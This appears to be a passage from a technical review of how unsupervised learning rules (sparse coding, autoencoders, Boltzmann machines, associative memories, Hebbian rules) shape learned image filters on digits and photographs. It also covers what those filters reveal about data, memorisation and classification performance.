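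In 2003, David Donoho and Victoria Stodden worked out conditions that guarantee a non-negative factorisation will recover the true parts. Every image must be a sum of parts, each of which can take several positions. Each part in each position must have at least one pixel that no other part uses, and all combinations of positions must occur in the data. They illustrated this with 256 drawings of a stick figure whose four limbs each have four positions. The method recovered the limbs, but the torso, which never moves and so breaks the conditions, appeared as a faint ghost in the other parts.

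Handwritten digits do not satisfy these conditions. Strokes shift and bend continuously, so slightly different strokes share most of their pixels, and most combinations of strokes never occur because they don't form digits. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that stroke filters are the true parts of digits, or that only one good set exists.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization*, brought the idea to Boltzmann machines by subtracting a penalty from the training objective,

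$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j}\min(w_{ij},0)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the penalty. When all weights are positive, every active unit can only make a pixel more likely to have ink. If one unit takes over more of a stroke, the others have to contribute less to keep the total right, and many weights shrink to zero. On MNIST, the penalised machine learned strokes and dots. The number of units it used levelled off at about 150 however many it had, whereas an ordinary machine used them all.

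The ordinary machine also learned strokes and dots, though they were harder to interpret. Digits apparently lead a model to learn parts even when it can use negative weights, and faces do so less. On the same 2,429 faces, the ordinary machine learned patterns that covered the whole face, and only the non-negative methods found parts. On a more varied set of 400 faces, non-negative matrix factorisation also failed to find parts, while the penalised Boltzmann machine still found them. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ partly by whether the filters made sense, so their pictures show that a non-negative machine can learn parts but not that it usually does so.

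Tubiana and Monasson's restricted Boltzmann machine allowed negative weights but not negative activities, so a unit could add its pattern, including a blank margin around the stroke, but never subtract it. Overlapping strokes did little harm because each pixel's total input was converted to a probability of ink, which cannot exceed 1.

### Strokes and loops shared across digits

Baiesi and Rosso (2025), in *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling*, got similar features from a machine with only 24 hidden units. It alternates between image and hidden units like a restricted Boltzmann machine, but uses separate weights for each direction, so its filters and basis functions can differ. They trained it on 5,000 MNIST images, 500 per digit. The units came to resemble strokes and loops, and many were active for several digits. Baiesi and Rosso conclude that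 the model learned reusable parts instead of a template for each digit.

They judged this by eye and did not measure how many kinds of digit each unit serves. They also report no test of this model on new digits. Still, it is very unlikely to have memorised the training set, because it has only about 38,000 weights to describe 3.9 million training pixels, and 24 units are far too few to give each training digit its own unit. Its small size also left it little choice but to share units between digits, so the result is weak evidence about whether a larger model would learn parts.

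The model's samples are also more constrained than its $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) possible codes might suggest. As the chain ran, certain sequences came up very often, such as a 1 followed by a 6 and then a 7.

### Is it only alignment?

All this evidence comes from centred digits, so units could be learning strokes at fixed places only because MNIST's preparation puts them there. In *'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines*, Harsh, Tubiana and colleagues (2019) tested whether local filters need alignment by training on unaligned data.

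Each image is a ring of 100 pixels with values of +1 or −1. Neighbouring pixels tend to agree, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly. At $\beta=1$, the correlation between two pixels falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 3.7 pixels of distance. Shifting a pattern around the ring does not change its probability.

A machine with a single hidden unit, trained on 10,000 such rings, nevertheless learned a filter with one peak, whose position depended mainly on the random start. The peak's width was a constant plus a term proportional to the correlation length. Harsh and colleagues explain that this width is useful because a filter that covers the whole ring evenly measures only the average pixel value, which is always close to zero, while a very narrow filter covers too few pixels to average out the noise.

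For weak correlations and plenty of data, they derived how the weights change. After rescaling the weights and the learning speed, the rule is

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=w_{i-1}+w_{i+1}+w_i\Big(w_i^2-\sum_k w_k^2\Big).$$

The first two terms spread weight to neighbouring pixels. Inside the brackets, the sum over all pixels limits the total, and $w_i^2$ makes large weights grow faster than small ones. Without $w_i^2$, the filter would spread evenly over the ring. The $w_i^2$ term arises because the pixels have only two values. It would vanish for Gaussian pixels, in line with Lufkin and colleagues' result for two-class networks. These effects balance at a peak about 4.5 pixels wide at half its height.

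With three hidden units, the peaks settled roughly equal distances apart, and with 100 they covered the whole ring. In very long training runs, the peaks drifted around the ring at random while keeping their distance from one another. Irregularities in a smaller data set held them in place for a while. The centred digits in MNIST presumably fix the positions of the strokes much more firmly.

Local filters appeared only with enough data. By Harsh and colleagues' estimate, a machine can detect the correlations among $N$ pixels in $S$ images if

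$$\beta>\ln\!\big(1+\sqrt{N/S}\big).$$

For 100 pixels and $\beta=0.5$, this requires about 240 images. With fewer, the weights looked like noise and the machine overfitted. Another machine was trained on rings where each pixel has one of ten directions instead of two values. With between about 12,500 and 50,000 images, its single unit had a preferred direction but still covered the whole ring. It became local only with more images. A filter that covers the whole image can therefore be a sign of too little data, even when the unit has already learned something real.

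These experiments show that local filters do not require alignment. Nguyen and colleagues' work suggests that alignment is not enough to produce them either, since the ordinary machine still learned whole-face patterns from carefully aligned photographs. But Harsh and colleagues' results do not explain the shape of the digit filters, because a one-dimensional ring has no strokes, angles or curves. Alignment probably matters for shape. A unit can learn a long curve only if that curve often appears in the same place, and in small random crops of the same digits, short bars and edges would be more common.

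## Experiments that change the learning rule or the images

Most of the comparisons so far changed several things at once. Changing only the learning rule or only the images shows what each contributes to a filter.

### Adding noise to an autoencoder

In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (2010), Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues trained autoencoders with and without noise on the same photographs. They used 12-by-12-pixel patches from Olshausen and Field's whitened images. Each network had one hidden layer, whose units passed their dot products through an S-shaped function. The decoder reused the encoder's weights, so the filters were also the basis functions (separate decoder weights gave similar results). All networks started from random weights and received 500,000 updates.

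| Hidden units | Training | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | no noise | small blobs |
| 200 | no noise | no recognisable structure |
| 200 | no noise, ten strengths of weight decay | at best some small blobs |
| 200 | Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 | Gabor-like |
| 100 | salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of pixels | Gabor-like, slightly less local |
| 100 | masking noise on 55% of pixels | oriented gratings |

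The plain network has 200 units, more than the patch has pixels, so it can copy its input, and many sets of weights do this equally well. As long as the units stay in the nearly straight part of the S-shaped function, the network still copies its input if all the filters are rotated together in pixel space. Training therefore does little to move the random starting weights towards edges. Lufkin and colleagues likewise note that autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines without extra constraints tend to learn weights that span the whole input.

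Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, does not solve the problem, because rotating the filters leaves this sum unchanged too. Vincent and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 1 and never got Gabor-like filters.

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so it does not favour any filter by itself either. But it is easier to remove when responses are sparse. Suppose the clean responses of a filter have a variance of 1 and the noise adds a variance of 0.25. If the clean responses are Gaussian, the best estimate of the clean response is 0.8 times the noisy one, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.2. Now suppose the clean response is 0 nine times out of ten and $\pm\sqrt{10}$ otherwise. The clean value can then nearly always be identified from the noisy response, and the error can fall below 0.01. A network that has to remove noise can therefore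 do much better if its units respond sparsely, and on photographs, local and oriented filters have sparse responses. The noise must be strong enough for this to matter, since Vincent and colleagues got the same filters with weak noise as with none.

They also tried salt-and-pepper noise, which sets a random fraction of the pixels to the lowest or highest possible value, and masking noise, which sets a random fraction to zero. They used fractions of 10%, 25% and 55%. Salt-and-pepper noise gave edge detectors, and masking noise gave a mixture of edge detectors and gratings. Networks with 50 or 200 units learned similar filters to those with 100.

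On MNIST, Vincent and colleagues changed only the fraction of masked pixels and started every network from the same random weights, so the same unit can be compared across networks. With no masking, most filters looked random and a few were small blobs of ink. With 25% and 50% masking, many more filters had a clear shape, including oriented strokes and parts of digits such as loops. Often a unit's filter looked random with no masking, with a little masking it was a small blob, and with more masking it was a stroke at about the same place and angle.

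Larger filters help when many pixels are missing. At 10% masking, a missing pixel has on average about seven of its eight neighbours left. At 50% it has four, and pixels farther along the stroke become more useful for estimating it. The digits were the same throughout, so the length of a stroke filter depends partly on the noise level the researchers chose.

Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012) saw a related effect in deeper networks that remove noise from photographs (*Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2*). Networks given patches of 21 by 21 pixels did better than networks given 39 by 39 when the noise was weak (a standard deviation of 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), but worse at standard deviations of 25, 50 and 75. The networks with small patches also had fewer units, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of patch size, but it fits the idea that distant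 pixels become more useful as the noise grows.

The plain network copies new patches as well as old ones, so random-looking filters do not mean that a model has memorised its training patches.

### Limiting the number of active units

A more direct way to control the filters is to fix how many units may be active for each image. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, compute all the dot products, keep the $k$ largest and set the rest to zero:

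$$z=W^{\top}x+b,\qquad \hat x=W\,\text{top}_k(z)+b'$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are biases. The network is linear apart from this selection, and there is no other penalty. Makhzani and Frey trained it on MNIST with 1,000 hidden units and different values of $k$. The filters grew as $k$ fell, because each active unit had to reconstruct more of the digit. They were very small pieces of digits at $k=100$, longer strokes at $k=40$, and so large at $k=10$ that they no longer split a digit into parts.

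To compare the codes, Makhzani and Frey trained a linear classifier on them with the autoencoder's weights held fixed. This is the error on the 10,000 test digits:

| Input to the classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| raw pixels | 7.20% |
| denoising autoencoder | 1.95% |
| restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.81% |
| $k=40$ | 1.54% |
| $k=25$ | 1.35% |
| $k=10$ | 2.10% |

For the best result, Makhzani and Frey trained with $k=25$ but gave the classifier the 75 largest activities, a number they chose on validation digits. The results for $k=25$ and $k=40$ differ by 19 test digits, not much more than chance could produce. With the code that had the largest filters, the classifier made 210 errors, clearly more than with either of these. Makhzani and Frey do not report the error for $k=100$, but they considered its filters too primitive for a linear classifier to combine well.

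The best $k$ is close to the 20 or so strongly active units that Tubiana and Monasson counted in their restricted Boltzmann machine, which they trained without setting a target for this number. This may be a coincidence, since the models and the ways of counting differ a lot.

They found the same trend with NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, using 4,000 units. Lower $k$ gave larger features, and classification error was 8.6% at $k=150$, lower than at $k=200$ (10.4%) or $k=75$ (9.5%).

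When $k$ is small, the network may also assign single units to groups of similar training images early in training, much as $k$-means represents every image by the nearest of a fixed number of averages. Units selected early keep being selected, and the others never learn. To avoid this, Makhzani and Frey started at $k=100$ and gradually lowered it to its intended value, say 15, over the first half of training. So a model's filters can depend on how training proceeds as well as on the final objective.

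They also trained 1,000 units with $k=50$ on a million 8 by 8 pixel patches from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. After contrast normalisation and whitening of the patches, the units learned local, Gabor-like filters. As in the 2006 experiments of Ranzato and colleagues, the same rule learned edge filters from photographs and stroke filters from digits, and the same caveat about cropping applies.

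Other constraints also affect whether filters learned from digits look like dots, strokes or whole digits. A group-sparse penalty applies to groups of units instead of single units, so that only a few groups are active for each image. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (2021) reports that an ordinary sparse autoencoder learned pen strokes from MNIST, while a group-sparse one learned shapes that resembled whole digits. Clustering the test digits by their codes recovered the ten classes with up to 80% accuracy for the group-sparse model and 54 to 61% for the ordinary one.

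*Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2016) describes a shift in the other direction. Some filters of an ordinary sparse autoencoder were blurred whole digits. Penalising negative weights produced strokes and dots, in line with what Nguyen and colleagues found for Boltzmann machines. Two other non-negative methods produced filters so small that they were hard to recognise as strokes.

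### From features to templates by changing an exponent

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, studied a family of models in which a single number largely determines whether the filters look like parts or like whole digits. An associative memory stores patterns and, given part of one, recalls the rest. Its energy is

$$E=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}F\Big(\sum_i \xi_i^{\mu}\sigma_i\Big),\qquad F(x)=\begin{cases}x^n & x\ge 0\\ 0 & x<0\end{cases}$$

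where $\sigma$ is the current state of the network and $\xi^\mu$ is the $\mu$-th memory. With $F(x)=x^2$ for all $x$, this is the classic Hopfield model. The state moves towards lower energy, and so towards a memory that it resembles.

The exponent $n$ determines how many memories take part in recall. Suppose an image has an overlap of 100 with one memory and 90 with another. The second memory contributes 81% as much to the energy as the first at $n=2$, but only about 4% as much at $n=30$. When $n$ is small, many memories can contribute to a decision, so each can hold a part that several digits share. When $n$ is large, a single memory dominates and has to contain nearly everything about the digit.

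To recognise digits, Krotov and Hopfield gave each memory 784 weights for the pixels and ten for the classes. They held the pixels fixed and let the network fill in the class. The memories started as random numbers rather than copies of training images, and training adjusted them to reduce the classification error on all 60,000 training digits, for 3,000 passes through the data. This training used labels, unlike that of the other models in this section. A network with exponent $n$ is practically the same as an ordinary network with one hidden layer whose units raise their positive inputs to the power $n-1$. At $n=2$ these are the rectified linear units that most deep networks used at the time.

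All the networks had 2,000 memories. For four of them, *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* shows 25 randomly chosen memories each and gives the error on the test digits:

| Exponent $n$ | What the memories look like | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | patterns that could help recognise several digits | 1.51% |
| 3 | patterns that could help recognise several digits | 1.44% |
| 20 | many recognisable digits | 1.61% |
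| 30 | mostly whole digits or large portions of them | 1.80% |

Besides showing the memories as pictures, Krotov and Hopfield counted how many digit classes each memory supports. At small $n$, most memories supported three to five classes, and at $n=30$ more than 40% supported only one. They also counted, for each test image, the memories that contributed at least 90% as much to the decision as the strongest one. At $n=30$, more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images had only one such memory, the strongest itself. Both counts also work for data that cannot be displayed as pictures.

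The networks differed in more than the exponent. Krotov and Hopfield tuned the other settings separately for each exponent, and for $n=20$ and $n=30$ they used a training objective that puts far more weight on the largest errors. The exponent is still the most likely cause of the change, since the energy formula predicts that change.

A large exponent also lets a network store many more patterns. By Krotov and Hopfield's formula, a network with 784 two-valued units can recall about 59 random patterns without error at $n=2$, about 15,000 at $n=3$ and about 2.4 million at $n=4$. So at $n=3$, a network could have stored 2,000 random patterns and recalled all of them, though the number may be different for digits, which resemble one another. Training on digits gave shared features rather than stored images, so a model's ability to store images is a poor guide to whether its filters will look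 like images.

The templates at $n=30$ were blurred digits, with blank margins where the training digits differ in line thickness. There were 30 training digits for every memory, so the network could not have stored each digit in its own memory. It misclassified only 36 more test digits than the best of the four networks. So a network with template filters recognized new digits well here, but this does not show that it could also generate new ones.

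*Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) treats the transition from features to prototypes as well known but describes the exact mechanisms of dense associative memories as unclear.

### Many rules find the same edges in photographs

Photographs give a more uniform picture than digits, provided that the learning rule can find sparse structure at all. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, wrote many learning rules for a single unit in one common form:

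$$\Delta w\propto x\,f(w^{\top}x)$$

The weights $w$ are rescaled to length 1 after every step. Rules of this type are called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps the other to fire. The function $f$ combines how the unit's activity depends on its input with how strongly the weights change with that activity.

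Sparse coding with one unit fits this form. The penalty on activity keeps the unit at or near zero unless the dot product is large enough, so $f$ is a kind of threshold function whose exact shape depends on the penalty. Independent component analysis fits too, since its activity is the dot product and its rule for changing the weights is nonlinear.

Such a rule increases the average of $F(w^{\top}x)$, where $f$ is the derivative of $F$. For example, $f(u)=u^3$ gives $F(u)=u^4/4$. On whitened patches, where every filter of length 1 has output variance 1, this rule maximises the excess kurtosis of the output, and $f(u)=-u^3$ minimises it.

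Brito and Gerstner tested ten functions and their negatives in the learning rule, with four runs each on a million whitened patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Seven of the ten gave local, oriented filters: two rectifiers, two functions from sparse coding with different penalties, the S-shaped function from independent component analysis, $u^3$ and $-\sin u$. The negatives of these seven gave patterns that looked random.

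The other three functions gave no oriented filters. With $f(u)=u$, the rule maximises the variance and so cannot distinguish between filters after whitening. The other two functions were symmetric, with $f(u)=f(-u)$. For these, the contributions of a patch and its negative cancel, so the rule can use only the small asymmetry between light and dark in photographs, and the resulting filters were local but not oriented.

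Without training anything, Brito and Gerstner predict which functions give edges by comparing the average of $F$ for a Gaussian variable with its average for a Laplacian variable, which has the same variance but heavier tails. If the Laplacian average is larger, the rule should learn edges. For $u^3$, $F(u)=u^4/4$ and the averages are 0.75 and 1.5, so it passes. If a function fails, its negative passes, so roughly half of all functions should work.

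Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 that sparse coding is sufficient to produce filters resembling those of simple cells. Brito and Gerstner showed that many other learning rules are sufficient too, including rules that describe how connections between real nerve cells change. This weakens the claim that Gabor-like filters confirm sparse coding. Even a single unit learned an edge filter, so neither an overcomplete code nor competition between units is necessary. Brito and Gerstner conclude that oriented filters alone are not enough to distinguish such models. Sparse coding is one of the rules that work, so their result is not evidence against it.

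Competition does affect how a unit responds. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020) compares three networks trained on one million patches of photographs: a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with S-shaped units, and sparse coding, in which active units inhibit each other. All three learned Gabor-like filters, but the sparse coding units responded to gratings over a narrower range of angles than the units of the other two networks. This difference comes from the interactions between units, so pictures of the weights would not reveal it.

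### The same photographs with different preprocessing

Brito and Gerstner also replaced their full whitening with Olshausen and Field's preprocessing, which is designed for a $1/f$ spectrum. In these photographs the exponent is closer to 1.2, so coarse patterns keep more variance than fine ones.

With four units, the filters covered most of the patch, because the remaining differences in variance dominated and the units learned something close to principal components. With 50 units, inhibition between the units made them learn different filters, which became more local. With 1,000 units, local filters were common. The images and the rule stayed the same, so one could conclude that the photographs contain waves or edges depending on how many units one trained.

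The leftover correlations may also explain why Vincent and colleagues got gratings with masking noise, since they used the same preprocessed photographs. A network can fill in a missing pixel using any correlation between that pixel and the others, and gratings capture such correlations well.

The differences between learning rules were smaller than these effects. Brito and Gerstner fitted Gabor functions to the filters of networks with 50 and 1,000 units and found that the range of shapes changed more with network size than with $f$. Incomplete whitening changed it even more. They suggest that work on matching the shapes of real simple cells should focus on network size and preprocessing. This complicates Rehn and Sommer's conclusion that the form of the sparsity penalty explained the shapes of their filters, although the two models they compared had the same number of units and the same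 kind of images.

### Changing the data and keeping the rule

Brito and Gerstner then applied the same kind of rule to other data. For sound, they used 400-millisecond segments of recordings of one English speaker, each represented as a grid of time against frequency. The learned filter covered a limited range of times and frequencies. They also simulated a unit that receives input from two eyes. The filter was similar for both eyes when they saw the same patch, but used only one eye when they saw unrelated patches, a simple model of misaligned eyes. Physiologists had found the same in animals.

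These experiments show that the filters depend on the training data, but not which property of photographs produces edge filters. Identifying that property requires images that match photographs in some respects but lack edges.

The usual control is Gaussian noise with the same spectrum as the images. Once whitened, this noise is the same in every direction, so it has no structure for any of Brito and Gerstner's rules to learn. Similarly, Ingrosso and Goldt's network learned no local filters from Gaussian copies of its images. But Gaussian noise also lacks the variations in contrast that photographs have, for instance between a smooth sky and a textured hedge, so a difference in results between the two could come from these variations instead of from edges.

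To separate the two, imagine whitened noise with a contrast that varies from place to place. Pixel $i$ has the value $d_i g_i$, where the $g_i$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 and $d_i$ is the local contrast, independent of the $g_i$. The output of a filter with weights $w_i$ then has an excess kurtosis of

$$\text{kurt}=3\left(\frac{\mathbb E[V^2]}{\mathbb E[V]^2}-1\right),\qquad V=\sum_i w_i^2 d_i^2 .$$

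This is positive whenever $V$ varies. As in the earlier example of a patch whose two halves have independent contrasts, this favours local filters, so a rule that maximises kurtosis would find them even on images that contain no edges. But the formula contains only the squares of the weights, so an edge detector and a checkerboard with weights of the same size get the same kurtosis. Patchy contrast can explain why a filter is local, but not why its light and dark weights line up into stripes. Orientation is therefore better evidence of edges in the images than locality is.

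High kurtosis is also a poor guide to the best size for a filter. In the earlier dead-leaves example, the difference between two neighbouring pixels had an excess kurtosis of 21. This drops to about 10 for pixels two steps apart, because an outline passes between them nearly twice as often. Maximising kurtosis on such images would therefore lead to the smallest possible filter, the difference between two neighbouring pixels, which would mostly pick up camera noise in a real photograph. On whitened photographs, Brito and Gerstner found a more sensible optimum at a width of three to four pixels for all five functions they tested, another sign of how much the preprocessing matters.

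### Oriented units from noise alone

Oriented units can develop without any images, so orientation is not conclusive evidence either. In 1986 Ralph Linsker, a researcher at IBM, published *From basic network principles to neural architecture*, which models a network with several layers of cells and no input from the environment. A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the activities at its two ends are correlated. The rules don't specify an orientation, but a layer of orientation-selective cells still emerged.

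Noise in the first layer is independent from cell to cell, but the wiring creates correlations in the second layer. Suppose each second-layer cell adds up the activity of three neighbouring cells in the first. Two adjacent second-layer cells then share two of their three inputs, so their correlation is 2/3. Cells two steps apart have a correlation of 1/3, and cells farther apart have none.

A third-layer cell that receives input from four neighbouring second-layer cells now has structure to learn. Under a linear Hebbian rule that keeps the length of the weight vector fixed, its weights move towards the leading principal component of the four inputs, which is positive everywhere. If the rule also forces the weights to add up to zero, they move towards about (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1) instead. This is light on one side and dark on the other, so the cell has become an edge detector, and it has never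 received anything but noise. (This is a simplified illustration, and Linsker's model has more layers and two-dimensional sheets of cells.)

Davey, Grayden and Burkitt (2022), in *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity*, worked out mathematically how cells in an earlier stage of Linsker's model develop round receptive fields with an opposing centre and surround. Because the input is pure noise, they traced this structure to the initial distribution of connections. They also showed that varying the density of first-layer cells with distance from the centre is enough to make third-layer cells prefer orientations that point towards or away from the centre, even though each cell's connections are spread evenly in all directions.

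Linsker had a biological reason to leave out images. Macaques have orientation-selective cells at birth, before they have seen any structured images (Linsker, 1990, *Perceptual Neural Organization*). At least some of their oriented cells therefore cannot come from learning the statistics of natural scenes during their own lifetime.

The filters in Linsker's model are local because each cell receives connections only from nearby cells. In sparse coding on patches, each unit has a weight for every pixel, so the connections don't explain why a filter is much smaller than the patch. The patch still limits how large a filter can be, and a filter that fills the whole patch with one light side and one dark side could be a principal component of noise. It therefore helps to know the patch size when looking at a picture of filters.

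### What one can infer from a filter

If a unit had weights for all the pixels of a patch but learned a filter that covers only a small part of it, the images probably had structure beyond their covariances. If the filter is also oriented, that structure most likely came from straight outlines. This inference is fairly safe for photographs because so many learning rules produce such filters from them. For the same reason, the filter is weak evidence about which rule was used, though it does exclude linear rules and rules that favor the least sparse responses. It is even weaker evidence about whether the model could generate a new photograph.

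The learning rule has a larger influence on filters learned from digits than on filters learned from photographs. The same 60,000 digits can give dots, strokes or whole digits, depending on the fraction of masked pixels, the number of active units or an exponent. This is probably because centred digits have recurring structure at every scale, from a blob of ink to the outline of a whole 7, whereas random crops of photographs have no recurring patterns larger than a short edge for a rule to learn.

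Whole-digit filters are therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless one knows how the model was built. A training set that is too small can produce them, but so can a low $k$ or a high exponent with the full training set. Comparing a model that learned strokes with a different kind of model that learned templates does not help, because the difference in filters may come from the learning rules.

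## Performance measurements: do recognisable filters make a better model?

Training on the same digits can produce filters that look like dots, strokes or whole digits, depending on the learning rule. To test whether such differences matter, researchers have trained a classifier on the hidden units' activities, computed the probability that a model assigns to held-out images, or reused the filters for a different task. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and the filters' appearance often predicted the score poorly.

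### Classification

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared four learning algorithms while keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. They cut random patches from the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, normalised the brightness and contrast of each patch, and used an algorithm to learn between 100 and 4,000 features from the patches. To classify a photograph, they computed the features at every position, added them up within each quarter of the image, and trained a linear classifier on the totals.

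Two of the algorithms were a sparse autoencoder and a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine. The other two, $k$-means and a mixture of Gaussians, sort the patches into clusters. On whitened patches, $k$-means found cluster averages that were sharply local and very similar to the filters of the sparse models. Each average is literally a template, the mean of a group of training patches. With as many clusters as patches, $k$-means would store the patches themselves. An algorithm can therefore produce edge-like pictures by averaging groups of training patches.

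Coates and colleagues turned the clusters into features in two ways. One sets the feature of the nearest average to 1 and all others to 0. The other gives each average a graded value,

$$f_k=\max(0,\ \mu-z_k),$$

where $z_k$ is the patch's distance to average $k$ and $\mu$ is the mean of all these distances. With distances of 1, 3, 4 and 8, the mean is 4 and the features are 3, 1, 0 and 0. This is the accuracy on the test images, using whitened patches of 6 by 6 pixels:

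| Features | CIFAR-10 | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| $k$-means, nearest average only | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| $k$-means, graded | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| $k$-means, graded, 4,000 features | 79.6% | 97.2% |

Raw pixels gave 37.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Among the models with 1,600 features, the largest gap is the 9.3 points between the two versions of $k$-means. These differ only in how they use the averages, so pictures of their filters would look the same.

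Whitening made the filters of the sparse models look more like Gabor functions, but its effect on their accuracy was ambiguous. It helped the Boltzmann machine with 100 features but not with more. Only the clustering algorithms clearly needed it. Every algorithm generally did better with more features and with features computed at closely spaced positions. Using only every second position lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points, more than the difference between the autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine. Deep networks trained with labels have since passed 99% on CIFAR-10, so these figures are useful only for comparing the methods tested.

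Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, tested networks with random, untrained weights. An earlier study by Jarrett and colleagues had reported 53% accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with random filters and 54.2% after training. Saxe and colleagues attribute this small difference to the pooling that follows the filters. In their networks, a pooling unit sums the squared responses of one filter at many neighbouring positions.

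On the earlier ring of four pixels, the filter (2, −1, 1, 0) has no obvious pattern. Among inputs whose squares sum to 1, a constant input gives the pooling unit a value of 4, a one-cycle wave gives 2, the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 gives 16, and an input that copies the filter gives 11.7. The unit therefore responds most strongly to a wave, although its filter looks random. Saxe and colleagues proved that for any filter that wraps around the edges in this way, the best input is a wave at the filter's strongest frequency, whatever the wave's phase. Without wrapping, a wave is still close to the best input. A picture of a random filter is therefore a poor guide to what the pooling unit detects.

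They compared random and trained filters in 11 network designs on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. A classifier on raw pixels reached 28.2%, the best network with random filters 53.2%, and the best trained network 59.5%. About four fifths of the improvement over raw pixels came without any learned filters. Training improved every design, but many trained networks did worse than random ones with a better choice of filter size, pooling size or spacing. Training also included a stage with labels, so the 6.3-point gain from training is not all due to unsupervised learning. On NORB, random filters in a well-chosen design reached 95.2%, about two points below the best result of Coates and colleagues.

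Learned filters made a clearer difference on digits. In *Learning optimal features for visual pattern recognition* (2007), Labusch, Siewert and colleagues learned 169 filters from 13-by-13-pixel patches cut at random positions in MNIST digits. For each digit, they recorded the strength of each filter's best match in each of nine regions. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the examples on either side, to recognise the digits from these 1,521 numbers.

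| Filters | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|
| none (raw pixels) | 142 |
| principal components | 92 |
| 160 ready-made Gabor functions | 75 |
| independent component analysis | 58 |
| sparse coding | 55 |

All four sets of filters were tested with the same classifier and feature extraction method. The difference of 37 errors between principal components and sparse coding is too large to be chance, but the difference of three between sparse coding and independent component analysis is too small to be meaningful. Ranzato and colleagues had earlier found that learned filters reduced the number of errors on MNIST by only about ten, perhaps because their network then adjusted all its filters using labels.

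These results fit together if classification performance depends mainly on whether the filters are local, and much less on the method that produced them. Labusch and colleagues compared local filters with principal components, which for random crops should be waves that fill the patch. Coates and colleagues mostly compared different sets of local filters.

The sparse activity that helps to produce local filters may also be unnecessary once they exist. Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (*On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification*, 2014) learned filters by applying sparse coding to whole images. They then classified images using either sparse activities, which require a computationally intensive optimisation for each image, or plain dot products with the filters at every position. Sparse activities did not improve classification in this setup, but they did help when the features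 came from overlapping patches, which represent the same pixels several times.

### The probability of held-out images

A classifier needs only the features that separate its classes. A model of the probability distribution has to account for everything in an image, and one can score it on any held-out image without labels. The usual score is the average log-loss,

$$-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_k),$$

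where $p(x_k)$ is the probability density that the model assigns to held-out image $x_k$. Lower is better. A model that gives every image twice the density of another scores one bit less. Dividing by the number of dimensions gives a figure that is easier to compare across patch sizes.

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, used this score to measure what oriented filters contribute. They took patches of 7 by 7 pixels from photographs of natural scenes and whitened them in several ways that differ only by a rotation, so any difference in score comes from structure beyond covariances. For each version, they fitted a distribution to the output of every filter and treated the outputs as independent. They also fitted a model without any filters, in which the density of a whitened patch $y$ depends only on its length:

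$$p(y)=\frac{p_r(\|y\|)}{S_n\,\|y\|^{\,n-1}}$$

Here $p_r$ is the distribution of lengths, which they described with two parameters, and $S_n$ is the surface area of a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions. Every rotation of the filters leaves this model unchanged. These are the scores on held-out greyscale patches:

| Model | Log-loss in bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| random rotation, independent outputs | 1.94 |
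| principal components, independent outputs | 1.90 |
| independent component analysis | 1.85 |
| length only | 1.65 |

Independent component analysis beats a random rotation by about four bits per patch, so it gives a typical held-out patch nearly 20 times the density. But removing the covariances helps far more. Whitening with a random rotation reduced the statistical dependence between the outputs, a related measure, by 3.13 bits per dimension compared with raw pixels, and the oriented filters reduced it by only another 0.08, or 2.4%. The further reduction was 3.2% with colour photographs and similarly small for larger patches.

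The length-only model improved the score more than three times as much as the oriented filters did. This is probably because contrast differs from patch to patch, which the length captures but a model with independent outputs cannot.

Eichhorn and colleagues also tested independence directly. They shuffled the output of each oriented filter from independent component analysis across patches, which keeps each output's distribution but destroys the dependence between outputs. They used the shuffled outputs to compute what random filters would produce. The resulting distribution was almost Gaussian, as the central limit theorem predicts for independent outputs. The outputs of random filters applied to the real patches had much heavier tails, so the outputs of the oriented filters must depend on one another.

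Other researchers had found larger gains. Michael Lewicki and Olshausen reported an improvement of 15 to 20% over traditional codes, but they had filtered their photographs beforehand. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that this filtering had already removed much of the covariance, which makes the remaining gain look larger. Another group had reported a gain of more than 100% on colour photographs. Eichhorn and colleagues used that group's images but could neither reproduce the figure nor find the source of the difference. They conclude that a set of linear filters with independent outputs captures little of the structure beyond covariances, not that this structure is unimportant.

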